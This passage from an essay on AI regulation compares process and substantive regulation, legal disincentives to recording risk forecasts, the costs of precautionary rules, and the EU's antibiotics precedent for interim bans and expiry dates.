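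The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to delay substantive regulation, but see it as a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. Their 15 proposals include registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, and several overlap with what Bommasani's group wants. When they compared countries in February 2025, the EU had at least partly adopted most of the 15, and the United States had adopted very few. California has since adopted several through SB 53.

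Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to be enough, because lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers in documents that a plaintiff can use in court. A careful lawyer would delete a forecast that the next model has a 25% chance of reaching a dangerous tier by June. A legal duty to write the forecast takes away that choice, and a company that complies can at least show that it was doing what the law required.

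The distinction between process and substance is less clear in practice. The Code requires developers both to estimate a risk, which is process, and to hold back a model if the estimate is too high, which is substance. The quality of the decision to hold back a model depends on the estimate, which may be only a verbal rating such as "moderate".

### What it costs to regulate conjecture

Critics of precaution can point out that people can imagine an unlimited number of harms. Suppose experts propose 100 of them, each with a 1% chance of being real. A rule against each costs €1 billion and would prevent €50 billion of damage if the harm is real. Together the rules cost €100 billion and prevent, on average, €50 billion of damage, even though each one sounds prudent because the possible damage is 50 times the cost. If the damage were €200 billion in each case, all 100 rules would be worth having.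 Lawmakers can't tell whether such rules are worth having without some estimate of probability, and for the worst AI risks the estimates differ more than a hundredfold.

Precaution can also cause harm, and that harm may be conjectural too. The antibiotics in the Pfizer case reportedly prevented some animal diseases, so banning them could have led to more sick animals and more use of antibiotics to treat them. Strict rules on AI might delay a medicine or drive developers to countries with weaker safeguards. Nobody has observed these harms on a large scale either, but a legislator who takes the precautionary principle seriously has to count them as well. The Commission's guidelines from 2000 require officials to weigh the disadvantages of acting as well as those of not acting.

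Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, concludes that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* (2025) reports that technology companies pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the AI Act, and that the Commission refused.

These arguments are strong against bans but much weaker against duties to test, estimate and report. Casper and colleagues note that leading developers had already promised to do much of this voluntarily. The cost also depends on how many companies have to comply. The Code suggests 20 working days as a suitable testing period for most risks. A test of that length is a small expense for a company that spends billions on training, but it could be a serious one for a small firm whose model passes 10²⁵ operations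 a few years from now while far behind the frontier.

Rules based on a forecast may also outlast it. The 1998 regulation described the antibiotics ban as an interim measure that the EU could reconsider after further research. The EU never lifted the ban, and from 2006 it banned the use of all antibiotics as growth promoters. Many scientists would say the precaution proved right. For AI, where a threshold can be out of date within a year, an expiry date would be a better safeguard than a promise to reconsider, because lawmakers would have to defend the forecast again to keep the rule.
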